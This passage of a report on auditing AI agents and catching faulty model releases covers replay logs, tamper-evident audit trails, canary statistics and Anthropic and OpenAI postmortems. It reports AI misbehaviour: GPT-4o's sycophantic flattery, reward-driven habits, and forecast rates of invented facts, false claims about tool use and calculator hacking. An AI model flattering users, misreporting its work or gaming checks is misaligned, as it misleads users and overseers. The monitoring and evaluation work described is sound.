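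The same fault may affect Sonnet's figure. In the published list for data operations, the last label is "quarantine", which was also Sonnet's most common decision on 49 of the 50 cases. If the software used the list in that order, some of the 84% could reflect the software's default rather than the model's choice. The 26% for sequences doesn't depend on reading the label, so it is more reliable.

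Later logging also overwrote some tool outputs, disproportionately in the groups whose decisions had differed, which an investigator would most want to examine. Other records had empty tool outputs. Khatchadourian withdrew a measure of which evidence each agent had consulted because analysing only the surviving records would have biased the result.

The logs for the Claude models listed temperature 0, but the requests omitted the parameter, so those models ran at the provider's default. The gap between Claude and the other models may therefore come partly from sampling. An earlier version of the DFAH text also called one model Claude Opus 4.5 when its identifier belonged to Claude Opus 4.

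### Claims that did not survive revision

The January text made much stronger claims, and an abstract for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, repeats them. Across 74 combinations of model and task at temperature 0, Khatchadourian reported that models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were fully deterministic and good enough for triage, while the largest models needed validation samples 3.7 times as large. Determinism also had a correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness, which is how well the retrieved evidence supported a decision. Khatchadourian used these results to advise which tier of model suited which regulated task.

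A revision with data from March 2026 undid most of this. Khatchadourian explained that the 0.45 rested on reconstructed data and was an artifact of simulated averages. The revision reported a correlation of −0.11 between determinism and accuracy across 21 combinations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31. This doesn't directly replace the old result, because the new runs didn't measure faithfulness. The new estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a relationship. Neither version of the data establishes whether determinism goes with better use of evidence.

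The claim about small models held up less well. Across three tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's decisions were unanimous in 94% to 100% of cases but matched the intended answer in only 20% to 42%. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the compliance alerts, which made its decisions easy to repeat. GPT-OSS-20B was in the tier with a target of 100%, yet its decisions were unanimous in only 62% to 86% of cases once it had tools. The revision also disclosed that the stress-test figures for redeployment, faulty data and market shocks were projections, not measurements.

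The October text drops the correlation, the accuracy claims and the advice by tier. It also omits a third task, on portfolio limits, because the task's labels and totals were inconsistent. It keeps the finding that measured repeatability depends on the level at which runs are compared, and it still treats support from evidence as something to evaluate separately.

The current text sets no universal thresholds. The March revision had set minimums of 95% determinism for high-risk alerts and 90% for tool sequences. Little evidence supported those figures, and a single number would suit few banks. A changed tool sequence may be harmless when an agent drafts a research note but serious when it releases a payment. A bank has to set the threshold for each task based on which differences would break one of its rules.

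### New replays with arguments recorded

DFAH-Bench repeated the comparison on newer models with better records. On July 23, 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the 100 cases. This time the software rejected unreadable replies instead of supplying a label. Ten of the 600 runs lacked a valid record. Each was in a different group of three runs by one model on one case, so Khatchadourian excluded all ten groups and kept 570 runs. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common version.

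| Model | Decision | Order of tools | Order, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

The faulty software therefore doesn't fully explain the old pattern. In about two-thirds of the groups where all three decisions agreed, the full records still differed. Sending every such case to a reviewer would overwhelm a bank's staff, so an escalation trigger needs to compare something narrower than the full record.

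In case DQ-003, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. In one run, it searched past fixes for "missing_cusip_ticker_corporate_actions" and found nothing. In the other two, it searched for "missing_cusip_ticker_lookup" and found an entry covering 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. It therefore had less evidence for one decision than for the other two. The strict comparison also counted differences in how the three runs worded their reasons to the reviewer. A bank could compare search terms, account numbers and amounts exactly, and leave out free text.

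An independent study gives some reason to worry less about differences in the arguments agents pass to tools. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, for 1,140 runs in all. The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Agents completed 90% of tasks correctly where tool sequences were most stable, compared with 61% where they were least stable. Argument consistency did not correlate significantly with success (r = 0.12, p = 0.31).

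Yagubyan concluded that variation in arguments is benign, but the data don't support a claim that strong. A run succeeded if it called the required tools, matched patterns in a few key arguments and gave a complete answer. A run with poorer search terms could therefore pass if its final answer looked complete. All the tools were simulated, and every run used temperature 1. For a bank, the result supports monitoring tool sequences first, but DQ-003 is a good reason to record the arguments as well.

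Yagubyan also suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run, since 60% of first differences occurred there. This takes little computation, but it misses the other 40%, and late steps are often the ones that change something. In case DQ-011 of Khatchadourian's older data, Qwen2.5-7B recorded "auto_fix" in all eight runs. Seven runs applied the fix in their fifth and final call, but one stopped after validating the fix and never applied it. A check of the first two calls would have passed that run.

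The averages also hid DQ-011. Another case, DQ-040, had one odd decision but identical sequences, and the two cases offset each other. Qwen's agreement was therefore 99.625% on both decisions and sequences, even though the two did not always change together. An operator should list the cases that changed next to any average.

Giving an agent less choice can make its paths repeatable. In a separate test, Khatchadourian had two local models reconcile records using a workflow that required the same four operations in every case, and ran each of the 50 cases eight times per model. Apart from one case with formatting failures, the decisions, final text, arguments and results repeated exactly. The cases and models differed from those in the other tests, so the fixed workflow may not be the only reason. Still, a bank that needs the same four checks every time can have ordinary code call them and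 leave only the judgement to the model. More specific instructions may also help, since arguments in Yagubyan's study were much less consistent on vague requests than on specific ones.

### Agreement between incomplete or wrong records

Replays can also match because every record has lost the same information. Khatchadourian took 48 runs with complete logs and deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from each log. Agreement stayed at 100%. A check that the logs were well-formed accepted them all. A check for required tool names flagged the 24 runs in which the tools were compulsory but missed the 24 in which they were optional.

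Comparing each log with a second record caught all 48. The dispatcher, which runs the tools, made that record by noting each call as it finished. The two records shared a process, so a fault affecting both could still go undetected. A bank could get a more independent check from the systems the agent calls, because a payment service or customer database usually has its own log.

An agent can also repeat a mistake. In the same experiment, a small Granite model had to escalate any discrepancy of 1,000 cents or more. In all three runs, it instead chose "investigate" for a discrepancy of 2,000 cents, and it made identical tool calls each time.

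A larger test found the same problem in software that approves an agent's actions. Khatchadourian wrote 108 banking situations, each with a correct verdict under explicit rules: allow the action, block it, or send it for review because evidence was missing. The general language model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Jev, a commercial service that picks from a list of categories, each judged every situation three times.

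| Measure | DeepSeek | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of repeats giving the most common verdict | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations judged wrongly all three times | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |
| Actions allowed despite missing evidence | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

A bank that picked the more consistent system would have picked the one that was wrong far more often. The rules and situations were artificial, and no outside expert checked the labels, so the error rates may not apply to real customers.

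Khatchadourian then put each system between an agent and a simulated bank. With only basic checks on the format of its actions, the agent completed 121 of 270 scheduled attempts. It completed 81 with DeepSeek approving its actions and 70 with Jev doing so. Each group had a few attempts with unknown outcomes, but not enough to change the order. The completion counts don't show which arrangement was safest, because a blocked action could have been either a mistake or a legitimate request.

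The logs showed that 259 of the 916 actions that should have gone to DeepSeek exceeded a size limit and never reached it. DeepSeek's replies contained a valid verdict 98% of the time, but only 70% of the eligible actions received one. An operator who monitored only the replies would have missed most of the failures.

### What an audit record must hold

Each of these faults points to something the record should contain.

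| Fault or gap | What to record |
|---|---|
| Software supplied a default decision | The model's raw reply, the extracted decision, and a mark if software supplied it |
| Later logging overwrote tool outputs | Each attempt under its own number, in storage that only allows additions |
| Tool outputs were empty | The value each tool returned, with different marks for "empty" and "not captured" |
| The log listed a temperature that the request omitted | The request exactly as sent |
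| The text used the wrong model name | The full identifier that the provider returned |
| Deleted calls left agreement at 100% | A second record from the component that ran the tools |
| Some actions never reached the approval step | The status of every planned run and every proposed action |

Logs should record each call individually. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that events logged for a whole run are not enough to reconstruct single calls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against log viewers that hide retries, since a retry may be the evidence in dispute. It also recommends that each record include its format version and distinguish evidence withheld by policy from evidence the system never captured.

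A list of calls doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to make them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes also recording the instruction behind each call, the permissions in force at the time, and the outcome of any policy check. The audit trail that Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* also covers decisions by the people in charge. It stores approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside technical events such as a new prompt or a rollback. An auditor can then see whether someone had approved the configuration that handled a disputed case. A bank can also have code check that an approval precedes every deployment.

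Ojewale and colleagues protect the trail by chaining its entries together. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so editing an old entry breaks every link that follows. Such a chain would have exposed the overwritten outputs in the DFAH logs. But a simple chain still passes verification if someone deletes the most recent entries, or if someone who controls the whole file recalculates every hash. A bank can deal with both problems by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party. The agent should also be unable to edit the log, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites the US standards agency NIST on this point.

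A chain cannot restore a call that the software never logged, which is why the dispatcher's separate record matters. Even a complete trail does not explain a decision. In DQ-003, it would show that one search found nothing and that the agent escalated anyway, but not whether the missing history would have changed its decision. The bank could test that by replaying the case with the other search result, provided it had kept the result itself.

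Privacy makes this harder. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. A hash can confirm that a document is the one the agent saw, but nobody can recover the document from it. If the bank deletes the fuller logs after 90 days and keeps the trail for seven years, then in year three it can still prove that a record is authentic but can no longer replay the case.

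## Release faults at Anthropic and OpenAI that their checks missed

A complete log lets an operator reconstruct a case that someone has questioned, but after a faulty release the operator may have millions of records that look normal and no reason to open any one of them. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in model-serving software, calls such failures silent because the server reports success and passes its health checks while the answer is wrong. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in vLLM that cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found it.

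Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own accounts of three episodes in which a release made their products worse and their checks didn't stop it. Outsiders can't verify most of the traffic figures in these accounts.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025, covers bugs in the systems that serve its Claude models. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use Claude through Anthropic's own products and API (the interface programs use to send requests) or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

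On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming 1-million-token context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

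On August 25, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few users who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, because parts of the calculation ran at different precision and gave different results for which token that was. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the last bug. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens could return entirely the wrong ones, but only with some models and particular batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

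| Fault | Start | Models | Fix or rollback | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 | 30, longer on some platforms |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet) | 3 to 8 |
| Wrong token selection | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 |

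Users complained from the start, in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only in late August. At about that time it posted a notice, quoted by the programmer Willison, that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours up to August 28 and that it had rolled back the serving software responsible. The dates match those of the corrupted output. If this was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before Sonnet 4. A sensible control would be to check every model that received a change as soon as one of them needs a rollback.

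Anthropic explains that its benchmarks missed the faults because the scores were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can end well despite a bad token. The company also wasn't running its quality evaluations continuously on the production systems. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the router is sending customers' requests to other servers.

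Anthropic also used canary releases, but doesn't report what it measured in them. A separate change 24 days later made the routing error serious, so there would have been little to detect in a canary of the original release. The token-selection bug occurred only at particular batch sizes, which a small canary group may never have produced.

User reports were confusing because symptoms and their frequency differed between platforms. Routing was also "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, although the fault affected only 0.8% of requests for most of August. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

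Anthropic's privacy rules, which protect customers, slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. Engineers could have gathered much of the missing evidence without reading conversations. A log of only each request's model, server pool, chip type and software version, and whether a program found stray characters, would have let them compare error rates.

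Anthropic wrote evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and committed to running them continuously in production. It added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and replaced the approximate token routine with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

### How an average hides a fault

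A hypothetical operator scores each request as a success or a failure. Healthy requests succeed 90% of the time and requests that hit a fault succeed 50% of the time. (Anthropic has not published such rates for its bugs.) If the fault affects 0.8% of traffic, the average falls by 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points, to 89.68%. To notice this, the operator compares n scored requests from a healthy system with n from the faulty one. Each group is called an arm, and the required size is roughly

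n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that one comparison in twenty gives a false alarm when nothing is wrong. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 140,000 requests per arm. At 16% of traffic the average falls by 6.4 points, and about 435 requests are enough.

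| Traffic compared | Success rate with the fault | Scored requests per arm |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% affected | 89.68% | 140,000 |
| All traffic, 16% affected | 83.6% | 435 |
| One server pool, 20% of its requests affected | 82% | 290 |
| Affected requests only | 50% | 25 |

The last row includes a correction for small samples, since the formula alone gives 17. That row applies only if the operator isolates the affected requests, for instance by selecting short requests that went to long-context servers. Including all requests to those servers would dilute the fault again, because they also handle long requests that belong there.

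Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance on running reliable services, describes the same dilution. If a canary receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests, the error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. Measuring the canary separately from the rest of the service, called the control, makes the 20% obvious. Google warns against replacing the whole system and comparing the periods before and after, because traffic changes with the hour and the day of the week. It also advises running one canary at a time and measuring over intervals no longer than the canary's run.

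Comparing the canary with the control wouldn't have been enough to catch Anthropic's routing error, because most requests in the canary would also have been unaffected. With 2,000 scored answers per arm, the hypothetical operator can reliably detect a drop of about 2.8 points. A fault as severe as the routing error would have to affect 7% of the canary's traffic to cause a drop that large. The operator therefore also has to break down the canary's results by server pool, chip type, request length and software version.

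Monitoring many slices creates false alarms. An operator who tests 100 pools at 5% significance should expect about five alarms when nothing is wrong. Tightening the level for each pool to 0.05% fixes this but requires about 2.4 times as many scored requests. The operator then needs about 50 requests per pool, or 5,000 in all, if every request in a bad pool is affected. If only a fifth are affected, the operator needs about 700 per pool, or 70,000 in all, and slicing reduces the number of scored requests much less. Slices work best when they match how engineers deploy changes, since a fault is likely to follow the same divisions.

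OpenAI used this approach in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent Codex had become worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team linked each piece of feedback to the cluster and hardware that had handled the conversation, and ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so the team removed them. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on for some users, because each was a possible cause of the problem.

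The Codex team concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, later traced a regression to version 0.43, released on October 1, 2025, and reported it on January 8, 2026. The team had evaluated every version from 0.40 onward, including 0.43. Splitting by version was the right idea, but the evaluations evidently didn't test whatever had broken.

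Code can check every answer for violations of an invariant, so no scoring is needed. Suppose a fault puts Thai characters into one English answer in 10,000 and makes each of those answers fail. The average success rate falls by 0.009 percentage points, and by the formula, detecting that drop takes about 170 million scored requests per arm. A program that scans 30,000 answers for Thai characters has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The program has to ignore translations, names and quoted text. If it still flags some normal answers, the operator needs to compare rates instead of reacting to a single hit.

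The Codex investigation found a fault that a check for unexpected scripts might have caught sooner. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose made the model switch languages mid-answer, in one example from English to Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At Anthropic, the same check could have caught some of the corrupted output but not the routing error, which had no such visible sign.

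Once a slice looks bad, engineers can run the same input through a slower implementation they trust and compare the results. Gu and colleagues examined 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang and found that developers had compared the software with another framework in about half. Anthropic's engineers similarly showed that the faulty token routine gave correct results on ordinary processors. Gu and colleagues also built a system that automates the comparison of intermediate values. It identified the faulty component on the first attempt in 80% of test cases, at about $30 per case.

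Customers can't see a provider's server pools, but some can watch for changes from outside. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted model endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. Averaging the probabilities removes most of the noise from batching. Hourly tracking costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a short benchmark. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

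However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter return these probabilities. The method is also better suited to changes that affect every request than to rare faults. It compares ten replies at a time, so if a fault affects 0.8% of traffic, the chance that it affects at least one of the ten is about 8%.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated April 23, attributes the decline to three changes to the software around the model. The API was unaffected, so a customer testing the same models through it would not have seen the problem.

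| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limits in the instructions | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium after some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay, and the company decided the trade was worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices telling them they could change the setting, but most kept the default, and after more complaints the company restored high effort. Better measurement would not have prevented this, because Anthropic already knew that results would be worse and misjudged what its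 customers preferred.

A programming error caused the deletion of reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the new code was meant to remove old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but it did so on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of its plan, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

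The error passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed it in most command-line sessions, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A 30-minute canary would not have helped, since no session that began during it could have been idle for an hour. Google advises running a canary long enough to be representative, which here means allowing for the length of users' pauses as well as the volume of traffic.

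An automated check could have caught the deletion without judging the quality of responses. After the one permitted removal, each new request should still contain the reasoning from later turns, and code can verify this by counting the reasoning blocks. Anthropic also thinks the bug made the servers recompute text they would normally have reused, which would explain complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Counting these recomputations separately for sessions that had been idle and sessions that hadn't would probably have pointed to the cause.

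Under the length limits, the model was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits.

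Detecting a drop from 90% to 87% at 80% power takes about 1,800 independent tasks per arm, so a smaller test set could easily miss it. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its test sets. It also released the limits on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users who switched to the new model got both changes at once. Those who stayed on Opus 4.6 got the new instructions without the new model, so they were the better group to watch.

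Users had collected a good deal of evidence themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik, gave the same figures and blamed an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, replied that this update changed only the display.

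As is usual with before-and-after comparisons, the logs were better evidence of a decline than of its cause. They also don't fully fit Anthropic's explanation, because the posted analysis dates the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Its author had lost most of the January logs, so the baseline is weak, but the earlier date could reflect another cause or harder work in February.

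Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It will also roll out changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, with a soak period in which each change runs for some time before wider release. These controls are well suited to faults like the length limits. They would catch another bug like the deletion of reasoning only if the soak period includes sessions resumed after long pauses and someone examines those sessions separately.

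### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

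OpenAI had trained the update by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

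Before release, the offline evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and released the update. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec has an entire section on sycophancy.

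OpenAI's A/B test missed this failure because it measured users' approval, and people often enjoy flattery. The update changed the model for everyone, so a larger sample would have helped little beyond measuring approval more precisely. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so the test had the same bias as the training. A more independent test would present the same quarrel from each person's side and count how often the model tells both that they are right.

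*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a *New York Times* investigation republished by The Star, reports that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the earlier model was already producing such conversations, returning to it removed the worst of the flattery but may not have fixed the underlying problem.

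OpenAI changed its review so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B results are good. The new rule doesn't specify how strong a tester's doubts must be to stop a release. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase with volunteers. It has since tried to predict a new model's failures from old conversations.

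A harmless case from the following year shows how hard that judgement is. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, a safety researcher at OpenAI noticed that the model kept mentioning goblins and asked colleagues to count the word. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but the team didn't find the level alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later analysis that split the traffic by the personality setting users had chosen. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic.

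The team used the split to trace the habit to a reward signal that favoured answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. By then, training had spread the habit beyond the Nerdy setting, and GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

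## Forecasting a new model's failures from old conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI counted how often GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins only after releasing the model. A company can look for such habits before release by giving a new model old conversations and examining its replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) tested this method, called deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The method works like replay, except that a different model writes the answer. It forecasts how often the new model will misbehave, for example in 12 of every 100,000 replies.

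The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. But overall they were no more accurate than assuming that each fault would stay as common as before, and one was too low by a factor of 21. They can help a company decide whether to begin a canary release, but they are too inaccurate to replace one.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 to compare three phones and then asks which is cheapest after tax. OpenAI picks one of the user's messages at random, here the question about tax, and deletes everything after it. The new model, GPT-5.4, then answers the question, with the earlier conversation, including GPT-5.2's comparison, as context. OpenAI does this with hundreds of thousands of messages, after software has removed details that could identify the users.

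An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Staff add any important ones to the list and finalise the instructions that an LLM judge will follow for each kind. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that the judge marks as showing it. If OpenAI releases the model, the same judge scores a sample of real replies under the same instructions.

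Because the same judge is used before and after release, comparing the forecast with the outcome can fail to reveal the judge's errors. If it misses half of all invented facts both times, the forecast and the measured rate can match perfectly while both are half the true rate. A close match shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the judge is accurate.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These models reason in writing before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a search or claiming to have finished a task.

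### Predicting whether a fault will become more common

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the new method, explains that the company uses this test for launch decisions. The test shows how a model handles hard requests, but it is less informative about how often ordinary use will lead to problems.

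Across the three upgrades from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, 13 of the rates that both methods could predict rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. No model ever failed its extremism prompts, so it couldn't predict any change, although the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's advantage is therefore based on few cases, but the three extremism cases show a real weakness in Challenging Prompts, which has become too easy.

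When a company decides on a release, it doesn't yet know which rates will change 1.5-fold. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation's accuracy when it forecasts a large change is more useful to know. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, it forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold 12 times and was right about the direction 10 times. One of the two mistakes could have misled a safety reviewer. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.2 would help with violent wrongdoing less than half as often as GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 19.7 to 24.9 per 100,000.

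### No overall gain over the previous model's rate

The simplest forecast assumes, without any simulation, that each fault will be as common with the new model as with the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that they could beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the results didn't support that hypothesis.

Their score measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were correct. For K faults in N replies and a forecast rate p, it is

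−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows seven of the faults, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
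| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common faults affect the average most. The simulation did very well on false claims about tools, but an equal loss on invented facts cancelled that gain. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference, and without it the two methods would have scored about the same. The null result shows that, for this release, an operator with last month's rates would have done about as well on average, not that the simulation carries no information.

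OpenAI's announcement leaves this result out. It compares the methods only on the 11 faults whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and the simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was for 8 of them. But this selection favors the simulation, because assuming that rates stay the same is wrong by at least 1.5-fold for all 11. The simulation was closer for only 3 of the 9 faults whose rates changed less.

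The researchers also report a strong correlation between forecast and actual rates (r = 0.91 across 60 pairs). Much of this correlation arises because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume nothing changes. The typical size of the errors is more informative. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate.

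The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table also came too late to affect the release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered the forecasts in the table on April 20. They first looked at the outcomes on April 21, so they couldn't have fitted the forecasts to them. The March forecasts showed no gain over the previous rates either (p = 0.64).

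The researchers corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts. One was that the previous rate of invented facts had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better. After the corrections, the simulation still beat Challenging Prompts on average (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

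### Errors from the simulated environment

A forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed since the old conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions the model works in. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. These requests were typical of those it received in deployment, so any large gap between the simulated and actual failure rates had to come from the environment. They also kept the environment fixed and compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users.

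The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since removed.

Changes in users' requests still matter. While a single model was in service, failure rates often varied more from week to week than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. The researchers drew conversations from long periods and now think recent ones would probably give better forecasts.

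Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, databases and websites. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI has another language model simulate each tool's response. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated run side by side and tried to pick the real one. At first the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

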